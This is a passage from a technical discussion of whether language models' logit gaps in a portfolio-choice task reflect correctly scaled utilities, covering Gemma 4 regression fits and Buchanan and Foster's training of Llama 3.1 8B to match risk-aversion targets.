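A model may give orderly scores even to unlikely answers because of what it has learned from other questions. In the portfolio task, return and risk explained 97.7% of the variation in Gemma 4's corrected logit gaps on the original 680 pairs, although many of the gaps were large. On random pairs, they explained 69%. Gemma 4's scores for the losing portfolio were clearly not arbitrary, but a regular pattern doesn't show that the scores have the right scale.

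Developers can also train the gaps directly. Buchanan and Foster chose a value of ρ, calculated the logit gap it implied for each pair, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to match these gaps. Their loss depends on the error in the gap, so an error of 1.8 logits adds as much to the loss for a very unlikely answer as for a close choice. With ρ targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, the trained models had estimated ρ values of 0.000087 and 0.00456 on new pairs. Both estimates are close to their targets, but by the reported standard errors each target lies just outside the 95% confidence interval, although the paper states that it lies inside.

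Training the model to match the gaps between two portfolios did not keep those gaps stable when a third was added. In the first version of the training with a target of 0.0001, the utility formula explained 99.97% of the variation in the two-option gaps, but adding a clearly worse portfolio changed the log odds between the original two by about 1.5 logits, or two units of utility. The change shrank to about 0.1 logits only after Buchanan and Foster set κ to 1, enlarged the training set and added loss terms that directly penalised such changes.
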